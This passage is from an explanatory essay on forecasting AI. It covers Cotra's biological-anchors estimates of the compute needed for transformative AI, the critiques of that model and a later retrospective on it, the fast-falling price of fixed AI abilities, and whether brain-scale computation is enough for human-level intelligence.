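If 1,000 copies of the finished model each ran continuously for three years, a training cost of $1.9 million would add about seven cents to the cost of each hour of work. So if 10^24 FLOP were enough, thousands of organisations could afford to produce the software, and the old objection would be much weaker.

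### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra thought it unlikely that 10^24 FLOP would be enough. To forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, she asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She made six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The table adds what each would cost at the rental price used above.

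| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP | Weight | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | $19 billion |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | $19 trillion |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | $5.7 × 10^15 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | $5.7 × 10^16 |
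| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | $1.9 × 10^20 |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | $1.9 × 10^23 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Her median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP of the simple calculation. Most of the difference is a thousandfold increase, which she called somewhat arbitrary, to allow for machines learning less efficiently than children. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 100 lifetimes of reading at human speed. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, language and physics that a network has to learn from scratch.

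GPT-3 nevertheless used only about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime figure. Dividing this by the 10^11 seconds in 100 lifetimes gives 10^12 FLOP for each second of experience, a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

The rest of the increase comes from an argument about markets. AlphaStar also took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation or slightly more could produce transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted values up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. This argument looks weaker now. AI companies have since spent vastly more on training, so the lack of larger runs by 2020 was poor evidence that they would not have been worthwhile.

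### The neural-network anchors

Cotra put most weight on the three neural-network anchors, which use current machine learning to estimate how much training a brain-sized network would need. In simplified form:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per second of experience, meaning the amount of data a person takes in per second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than nature's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses she estimated the brain has. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a network with P parameters. She took K and α from machine-learning theory and experiments. Her α is around 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data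 points.

H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. For a network that predicts the next word, one word is enough. For one that handles customer-service calls, it may take a whole call, and for one that learns whole professions, it may take months. At the short-horizon median of 32 seconds, 10^31 FLOP is enough for about 3 × 10^13 data points. With a horizon a thousand times longer, each data point takes a thousand times as much computation.

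The average horizon of the training tasks was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and a simple model of hers shows why. In it, a share q of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 80% and 4.4 years if q is 20%. The cost of training therefore depends on how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, which nobody could measure in 2020.

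### The genome and evolution anchors

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and the brain-sized network has hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters. The genome anchor is based on the assumption that a network with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes could learn what evolution learned. This smaller network would need far fewer data points, but each would last one to 32 years, about as long as a generation.

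Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network. As a test, she considered mice, whose genomes are about the same size. By the same reasoning, training a network to learn new video games quickly should have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, but no such network existed despite various attempts.

For the evolution anchor she multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation of all the animals alive at any moment. Most of those animals were tiny, so she used the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor:

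10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She thought engineers could use less computation than evolution did, since evolution did not choose its population sizes to save computation and animals often survive or die by luck. By her figures, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet the program could do much more than the first animals with neurons. However, the total for evolution includes only brains, and a developer repeating the process would also have to simulate the animals' world, which could take far more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

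### From FLOP to a date

To get a date, Cotra forecast how soon developers could afford these amounts. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between the anchors.

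Cotra estimated a 10% chance that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, she called her estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the graphs without their context. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 15%.

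### Whether the anchors constrain the date

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. Evolution changes genomes at random and keeps whatever reproduces, while machine learning calculates which direction of change in each parameter will reduce the error. Yudkowsky argued that the two processes use computation so differently that the amount one needed is almost useless for predicting the amount the other will need. He compared the anchors to inferring, from the fact that the brain runs on 20 watts, that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, a conclusion nobody would draw.

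He also expected researchers to find new methods that the model left out. He thought that if deep learning could not produce human-level AI before the 2050s, people would probably invent something better in the meantime, so a median of 2050 was predictably too late. He saw the report as the latest in a line of biological estimates that began with Moravec, and wrote that someone will publish another such estimate two years before human-level AI arrives, predicting that it is still 30 years away.

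Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions that the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had asked when developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute force, training one enormous network, but had not claimed that they would build it that way. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that Cotra's method had most of the weaknesses critics had found, but still considered it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI would arrive.

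An upper limit of this kind makes sense, because if a crude method would work by 2050, a better one can only bring the date forward. But this reply concedes much of Yudkowsky's second point, since Cotra had published the date as a median, not an upper limit, though she also warned that, because better methods might be found, her model probably understated the long-run chances.

A commenter on Cotra's announcement defended the framework by comparing it to a climate model, in which the anchors are starting values that users can replace. Someone who thinks that data will run short before chips do, for example, can raise the estimate of what training requires and keep the rest. This flexibility also means that the framework provides no date until someone supplies that disputed estimate.

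The anchors also differ by a factor of 10^17, or 56 doublings, from the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP to the evolution figure of 10^41. At the doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years that fit recent chip prices, closing that gap would take 96 to 141 years. The classic argument would still work if the brain estimate were off by a factor of ten, but no argument that simple works with an error this large. The anchors give a useful date only if spending grows and algorithms improve much faster than chips do.

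### How the forecast held up

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, finds that Cotra's forecasts of chip prices and companies' willingness to spend were close to correct. Current rental prices support the finding on chip prices. Her model assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP of training in 2025. In October 2026, a dollar bought 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP, based on a chip rental price of $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation.

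Cotra wrongly expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's later data put the annual gain at about 200%, tripling efficiency each year. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and she relied mainly on one study of image recognition. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* noted in February 2022 that she had put most of her effort into the distribution of training requirements, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into prices, spending and algorithms.

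Alexander writes that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, but forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply even slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year.

The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. The $1 billion training run that Cotra's model assumed for 2025 would buy only 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | Cotra's rates | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
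| Algorithmic gain, 2020 to 2025 | 3.7-fold | 243-fold |
| FLOP still required in 2025 | 8 × 10^33 | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| Growth in effective compute after 2025 | 2.5-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
| Years until the run is affordable | 18 | 5 |
| Date | 2043 | 2030 |

The second date agrees with a more careful recalculation. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to account for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

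That date depends on spending as well as algorithms. Physical computation accounts for a factor of 3.6 in the 10.7-fold annual growth, and at that rate it would increase about 900-fold in just over five years. If chips deliver 32% to 50% more computation per dollar each year, that would cover only a factor of four to nine. The cost of the training run would therefore have to rise from $1 billion to between $100 billion and $200 billion, and the higher figure is about what buyers spent on all AI chips in 2025. If spending stops growing sooner, the date will be later even if Cotra's anchor is exactly right.

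Astral Codex Ten also assesses the model's critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist had called the model little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks this was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two uncertain numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He had also objected that the model was overconfident because it treated the rates of progress as fixed values.

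Alexander sees no shift since 2020 large enough to make training computation a poor measure of progress, so Cotra's assumption of smooth growth has held up. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The disagreement is now partly about what counts as a new method. Around 2024, developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, and the length of the tasks that AI could complete started to grow faster. Alexander considers this change too small to be the shift Yudkowsky predicted, but it brought gains that training computation alone does not measure.

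Horizon length is also unsettled. Cotra defines it as the time it takes to get feedback in training. Alexander confuses this with the length of the tasks that finished models can do, which the testing organisation METR measures. He argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is progressing through tasks that take hours. But language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost at once, and they can now complete tasks that take people hours. This suggests that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, which favours the anchors that require less training compute. Developers now also train models on longer tasks, however, which weakens this evidence.

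Some forecasters have kept Cotra's framework but replaced its biological comparisons, such as the one with evolution, with trends in what AI models can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute required from METR's measurements of coding tasks, but forecasters still have to decide how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace an engineer.

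### Frontier models and the lifetime figure

Google's language model PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the October 2026 rent, that much training would cost less than $5 million. According to Epoch AI figures collected by Longterm Wiki, more than 30 models had each been trained with over 10^25 FLOP, or ten times the lifetime figure, by June 2025, and the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

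If the largest runs have kept to that trend since PaLM, they now use 2 to 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP each, and renting the hardware for one would cost $4 billion to $7 billion. Not every leading model follows the trend. GPT-5, released in 2025, is estimated to have used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4 but less than GPT-4.5, which came out before it. A reasonable guess for the largest runs of late 2026 is therefore 10^26 to a few times 10^27 FLOP, equal to 100 to a few thousand human lifetimes of computation at 10^15 FLOP/s.

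Cotra's figures assume 2020 methods, so comparing them with today's training runs requires adjusting for better algorithms. Threefold annual gains over six years multiply to about 730, which makes today's largest runs equivalent to roughly 10^29 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds her adjusted lifetime median of 10^28 and is within a factor of about 100 of her short-horizon anchor, but it is still at least 10,000 times below her medium-horizon anchor.

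PaLM could not do everything that a 32-year-old can, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2022. There are several possible reasons, and they imply different forecasts. The brain may perform more than 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, which is far more than PaLM used and which the largest models have reached only recently. Or the estimate of the brain may be right, but a child's brain starts with structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. In that case, the lifetime figure leaves out most of the computation. Children also learn by acting on the world, and a model trained on text may lack the right experience no matter how much text is used.

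The brain may also have a better learning algorithm, which researchers could discover. For this reason, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a post from September 2021, takes the lifetime figure more seriously than Cotra did. Anyone who worked out how the brain learns would still have to rewrite the algorithm to run efficiently on many chips, and would probably need several attempts at training. Even 100 attempts at 10^24 FLOP each would cost only $190 million at today's rents. In 1998 such a discovery would have had to wait for hardware, but the chips needed to use it are already running, and many companies could afford to rent them.

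## How better software lowers the price of a given ability

Training a model is a one-off cost, but buyers pay every time they run it. Moravec and Kurzweil expected the cost of running a model to fall only as fast as the price of computing. But the number of operations a program needs for a given task also falls, and lately it has fallen faster than the price of each operation.

An ability that AI already has can get cheaper in four ways. Chips deliver 32% to 50% more computation per dollar each year, based on the doubling times that fit recent data. Better algorithms let a smaller model, or one that writes out fewer reasoning steps, give equally good answers. Companies learn to run models more efficiently, for example by answering many users' questions in one batch. Sellers also accept lower profit margins when competitors catch up.

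The classic forecasts accounted only for better chips, which lower p in the cost formula. Better algorithms lower B, which the formula treats as a constant.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's level has since fallen about threefold a year. Language models have gained efficiency at a similar or faster rate, sixfold a year by one recent estimate. Most of the improvement came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

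If better software cuts the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, that computation halves every seven and a half months, while the price of chips takes 1.7 to 2.5 years to halve.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a company owns chips that perform 10^15 FLOP/s and its algorithms become three times as efficient, the same chips can do work that previously required 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 from chips, 2.5 from growing investment and 3 from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

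The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which uses this factor in a model of AI research, reports that existing estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude. Many of those estimates also concern training, and a model that is cheaper to train is not always cheaper to run.

Researchers measure gains in software efficiency by comparing how much computation two programs need for the same task. Until someone writes a program that matches a human brain, nobody can measure how quickly later programs reduce the computation needed, so researchers can't simply apply a threefold annual gain to Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

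### The cheapest way to reach a given score

For abilities that AI already has, the price can be measured directly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, did this for Epoch AI with five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, each covering mathematics, science or games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates, varying the model, the setting for how long it reasons, and the limit on the length of its output. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the method and results.

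The result is a price per question. AI companies charge by the token, but a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

The price of achieving a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, 7.9% of the original price (0.53^4) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall. Prices fell faster on mathematics problems (16- to 19-fold a year) than on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

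The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Their most striking example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% at an average price of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The unrounded prices give a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, so the example illustrates the early phase of the decline rather than the average rate.

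The decline is also uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An average decline of 13-fold a year can therefore include long periods when costs barely fall.

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. TechSpot notes that their computing data end in 2001, before developers used GPUs for AI. But the comparison would look much the same with recent chips, whose price halves about every 1.7 years by the faster estimate.

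### Separating algorithms from chips and margins

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much of the fall in price comes from software. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025.

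The cost of a given level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper summarises these rates as 5- to 10-fold. On a third benchmark, of real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 observations the data are also consistent with no fall.

To remove the effect of margins, they repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies host these models and compete on price, so the price should be close to the cost of the hardware. For open-weight models the cost fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues then allowed for hardware getting 30% cheaper each year:

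4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2

So algorithms, defined to include better training data and everything else that isn't hardware, cut the cost by a factor of about three each year. Dividing instead by the 32% to 50% annual gains in computation per dollar gives a similar factor, 3.1 to 3.5.

Margins seem to matter more on some tests than on others. On the science questions, the cost for all models fell 1.15 times as fast as the cost for open-weight models, while on the mathematics it fell 2.5 times as fast.

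The threefold figure depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues counted every open-weight model, including those that earlier models had already beaten, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Buyers who always switch to the best offer get the faster rate, which is the better measure of what the technology can do but a poor guide to what an average new model costs.

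Roodman tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores over more than three years, up to mid-2026, while Gundlach and colleagues fitted one trend across all scores over 19 months that ended before the price drops of 2026. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates also have wide margins of error. Their 90% confidence interval for mathematics runs from 5.3- to 26-fold a year, which includes Roodman's 16- to 19-fold. For science questions it runs from 2.4- to 11.5-fold, and the upper end is just below Roodman's overall average of 13-fold.

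They agree about the slowdown. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, little faster than chip prices alone. The lowest scores represent older abilities, since AI models reached them first.

Both studies report slower price declines than Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in which prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the milestone. That estimate used the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models produce.

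### The average price across the market

The price falls much more slowly for someone who doesn't constantly look for the cheapest adequate model. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a single ability score for each of several hundred models and used list prices to calculate how the price per token changed at constant ability. It fell by about 40% (1.7-fold) a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the ability scores gave falls of 29% to 59% a year. The price did not fall during the first seven months of 2026.

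The prices of individual models fell only 7% a year. Almost all of the improvement came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. By its measure, the price at constant quality fell about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold.

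These figures at first seem hard to reconcile with the price drops that others report for the same months. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that the cost per task at one level of a widely used index of AI ability fell 56-fold in under six months, from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August.

Much of the gap comes from averaging. One very cheap new model can set the price of a given ability for anyone willing to switch, but Zhu's index gives it the same weight as each of the hundreds of other listings. Zhu also calculated an index for 56 models with usage data from 2025. Prices in that index fell about 21-fold a year when popular models got more weight, and 7-fold when all 56 counted equally. Both declines are much faster than the main index's, but they come from a small sample in a single marketplace.

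A buyer with a well-defined task who checks the market every few months can therefore expect roughly the 5- to 13-fold falls in price. But a company that has built a product around one model would have to test a replacement before switching, and may save very little until it switches.

### From $1 billion to $1,000 in ten years

Genewein and colleagues extend these trends to show what would happen if they lasted. They leave out growth in investment, because it buys more computing without making a task cheaper, and multiply the other two factors:

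1.5 (chips) × 3 (algorithms) = 4.5

Rounded down, the estimate is a fourfold fall in cost each year, which compounds to a factor of about a million (4^10) over ten years. At that rate, a workload that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten.

If only chips improved, the cost would still be $17 million after ten years. The forecast of very cheap AI therefore depends mostly on software, which lowers the cost by a factor of 59,000, compared with 58 for chips.

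Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could then afford the kind of AI run that now produces major mathematical results, such as OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. They expect that the cognitive work today's AI can do will become a commodity, even if the best models stop improving.

They also give reasons for caution:

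- Each growth factor is uncertain, and the uncertainties compound when multiplied.
- Researchers have not yet measured efficiency gains in running models over a whole decade.
- More advanced models may need much more computing, and much useful work may require those models. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI also helps the attackers.
- Companies may use the extra computing for AI research or simulations instead of serving customers.

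They think a good deal of commoditisation is likely even if their figures are wrong by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years.

The uncertainty about the rate is larger than the rounding from 4.5 to 4 suggests. The projection's threefold figure for algorithms comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who got it by dividing out the gains from hardware. Multiplying by 1.5 puts those gains back, so the projection in effect takes a 19-month trend in the price of open-weight models and extends it to ten years. On science questions, the 90% confidence interval for that trend is a 2.2- to 9.6-fold fall in price per year. After ten years, the $1 billion workload would cost about $385,000 at the low end of that range and 14 cents at the high end.

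The other measures of price give an even wider range.

| Basis | Fall in cost per year | $1 billion workload after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.5-fold | $17 million |
| Average list price per token (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | $6 million |
| Marketplace price at constant quality (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.3-fold | $5,900 |
| Chips and algorithms (Genewein and colleagues) | 4-fold | $954 |
| Cost of a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | $102 to 10 cents |
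| Cheapest way to a given score (Roodman) | 13-fold | Less than 1 cent |

None of these studies covers a period long enough to support a ten-year forecast, and Zhu explicitly rules out using his rate for one.

A constant rate is also a doubtful assumption, because the price of any given ability falls more slowly as the ability ages. Suppose the price of a workload starts falling at Roodman and Bye's initial rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the rate keeps slowing in the same proportion until only the 1.5-fold annual gain from chips is left, the price would still fall about 18,000-fold over ten years, with most of the reduction in the first four or five. The $1 billion workload would then cost around $56,000.

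### Test scores and finished work

Useful work can remain expensive even when the price per exam question is low. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that finishing a real task also takes retries, supporting software, automatic checks and a person who approves the result, and expected the price of completed, checkable tasks to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

If a task takes $10 of AI and $20 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total from $30 to $20.77. Further price cuts can save at most another 77 cents unless the AI also becomes reliable enough to need less checking.

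Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. Estimates for different periods ranged from a fall to a rise, and every confidence interval included zero change. This is weak evidence against Roodman's result, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and the data covered just 14 of the 87 models that had at some point been the cheapest way to reach a given score.

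Some work gets cheaper almost as fast as the models do. CatalystNeuro, a software company that works with neuroscientists, needed a model to read about 10,000 papers to find out how often researchers reuse shared datasets. In March 2026, the job would have cost several thousand dollars. In August, it cost a little over $100 with a model as capable as the best ones from that spring. The job suits AI because the model answers the same narrow question about each paper, and an occasional wrong answer does little harm.

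Test scores can also rise without any gain in ability. If benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, the model may have memorized answers it could not work out. A small, cheap model would then appear to match a larger one, and the price of the ability would seem to have fallen. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six of the nine that could be tested showed them, although there are other possible explanations. When he took the ability scores at face value, removing those six reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. The ranking of the models stayed almost exactly the same, so a benchmark can show which model is better and still give a misleading rate of price decline.

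### Subsidies and copied models

All these studies use the prices that companies charge, not the cost of providing the service. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may come from a subsidy that will end.

A constant subsidy would make AI look cheaper than it is, but would not affect how fast the price falls. A growing subsidy could speed up the fall, but it would have to grow enormously to explain the trend. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If a company went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them over those three years, that would account for a factor of four. The remaining fall of about 550-fold would still be more than eightfold a year.

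The prices of open-weight models suggest the same. They fell more than fourfold a year, and the companies that host these models have no training costs to recover and little reason to sell at a loss for long. Subsidies could matter more for the slower estimates. Zhu warns that list prices may be far from costs, and that unpublished discounts for large customers could make the true fall faster or slower than his index.

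Copying is a bigger problem for long-range forecasts. In a method called distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can reproduce much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the running cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may help explain why the price falls fastest at the highest scores.

Distillation saves users money, but the price of the small model leaves out the cost of training the large model it copies. If companies stopped paying for larger models, distillation could lower prices only for abilities that already exist. The rate at which copies get cheaper is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost a company to be first to reach a new level of ability.

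### The rising cost of the best models

The best performance available has become more expensive, even as each fixed level of performance gets cheaper. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* attributes this to reasoning models, which do better on many tasks when they reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles.

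The price of a given ability can fall while the cost of setting a record rises. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but improving the score by 1% takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Their estimate of the rise is rough, since only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

Part of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more per question. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant. The difference was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, where record scores improved 12% to 14% faster than scores at constant cost.

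AI can cost more per task and still be as competitive with people, because the tasks have grown too. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the cost of AI with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model uses $3 of computing on a job that would take a $50-an-hour worker one hour, and its successor uses $300 on a job that would take the worker 100 hours. The cost per task has risen a hundredfold, but both models cost 6% as much as the worker. The post suggests that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind.

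High costs may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that users pay for inference every time they use a model, but the price of reaching a given level of performance soon falls. If the cost of the best performance triples each year and the cost of a fixed level falls 5- to 13-fold, this year's best performance costs 15 to 39 times as much as last year's best does now.

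Many buyers do not wait for that discount. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of marketplace revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and keeps about 4% after a year. Newer models from rival companies take most of what it loses. Total spending has also risen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

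The falling price of a fixed ability may not help at all with work that today's models can't do. Tadepalli's model of AI research separates efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing can do, from capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. He objects to the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo the lead developer of the original GPT models. In his model, greater efficiency multiplies the number of AI researchers, but the tasks that none of them can do eventually delay the rest of the work.

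## Whether brain-scale computation yields human-level intelligence

The last premise of the classic argument is that a machine with the brain's computing power and suitable software would have human-level ability. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is about right, such hardware is already easy to get, since one H100 has that peak speed and rents for less than $3 an hour. People disagree about how much the hardware matters. Moravec thought computing power sets the pace of progress in AI, his teacher John McCarthy thought ideas do, and AI Impacts treats the two as partial substitutes.

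### The case for computing power

Moravec based his view on robot vision. A program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow complex grey patches at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. About 1,000 MIPS was enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space. On this account, faster computers also make new kinds of program practical. At 1 MIPS, programmers did best by crafting every step by hand, but at 100 MIPS there were too many parameters for a person to set, and programs that learned from examples worked better.

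The later history of neural networks fits this well. In a blog post comparing brains with deep learning, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers notes that solid ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on the computers of the time but led to rapid progress once researchers ran them on GPUs.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), turned the same observation into advice. He argued that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps at first but later holds the program back. Someone else then overtakes them by using a general method with far more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal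 tract.

Three of Sutton's four fields are also on Moravec's list, so both are open to Hanson's objection that such fields provide little evidence about problems that depend on knowledge. Language looked like the best example of such a problem, but language models got their knowledge of the world by training on text, without anyone entering it by hand, and they improved as developers used more computation. This is better evidence for Moravec's view than anything he had in 1998.

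Neither Moravec nor Sutton thought computation was enough by itself. Moravec credited the rise of computer chess to "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Sutton wrote that massive computation was effective once researchers had found a way to use it, and he named only two methods, search and learning, that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

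Cryptocurrency mining shows that a large amount of computation does not produce intelligence without a suitable method. From 2018 to 2022, Ethereum miners ran the equivalent of about three million high-end graphics cards to guess numbers. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, those cards could have performed about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is what 50,000 human brains would perform over a lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

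### The case for missing ideas

Moravec recalls that McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. Those computers ran at about 10^6 operations per second. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and he joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

No one has found a program that would prove the strong form of McCarthy's claim. A language model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, needs about 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token. One of the computers he had in mind would have taken almost 18 hours to produce each token, even with enough memory. The failure to find a far better program in fifty years doesn't rule out that one exists.

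Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, gave a more moderate version in the exchange that Hanson opened in 1998. Moravec's emphasis on speed surprised him. He recalled the "fifth generation" AI project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, "and not much came out of it". He considered speed necessary for intelligence, but thought a machine also needed the right structure. Unsolved problems included how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, and whether an intelligent machine needs a body.

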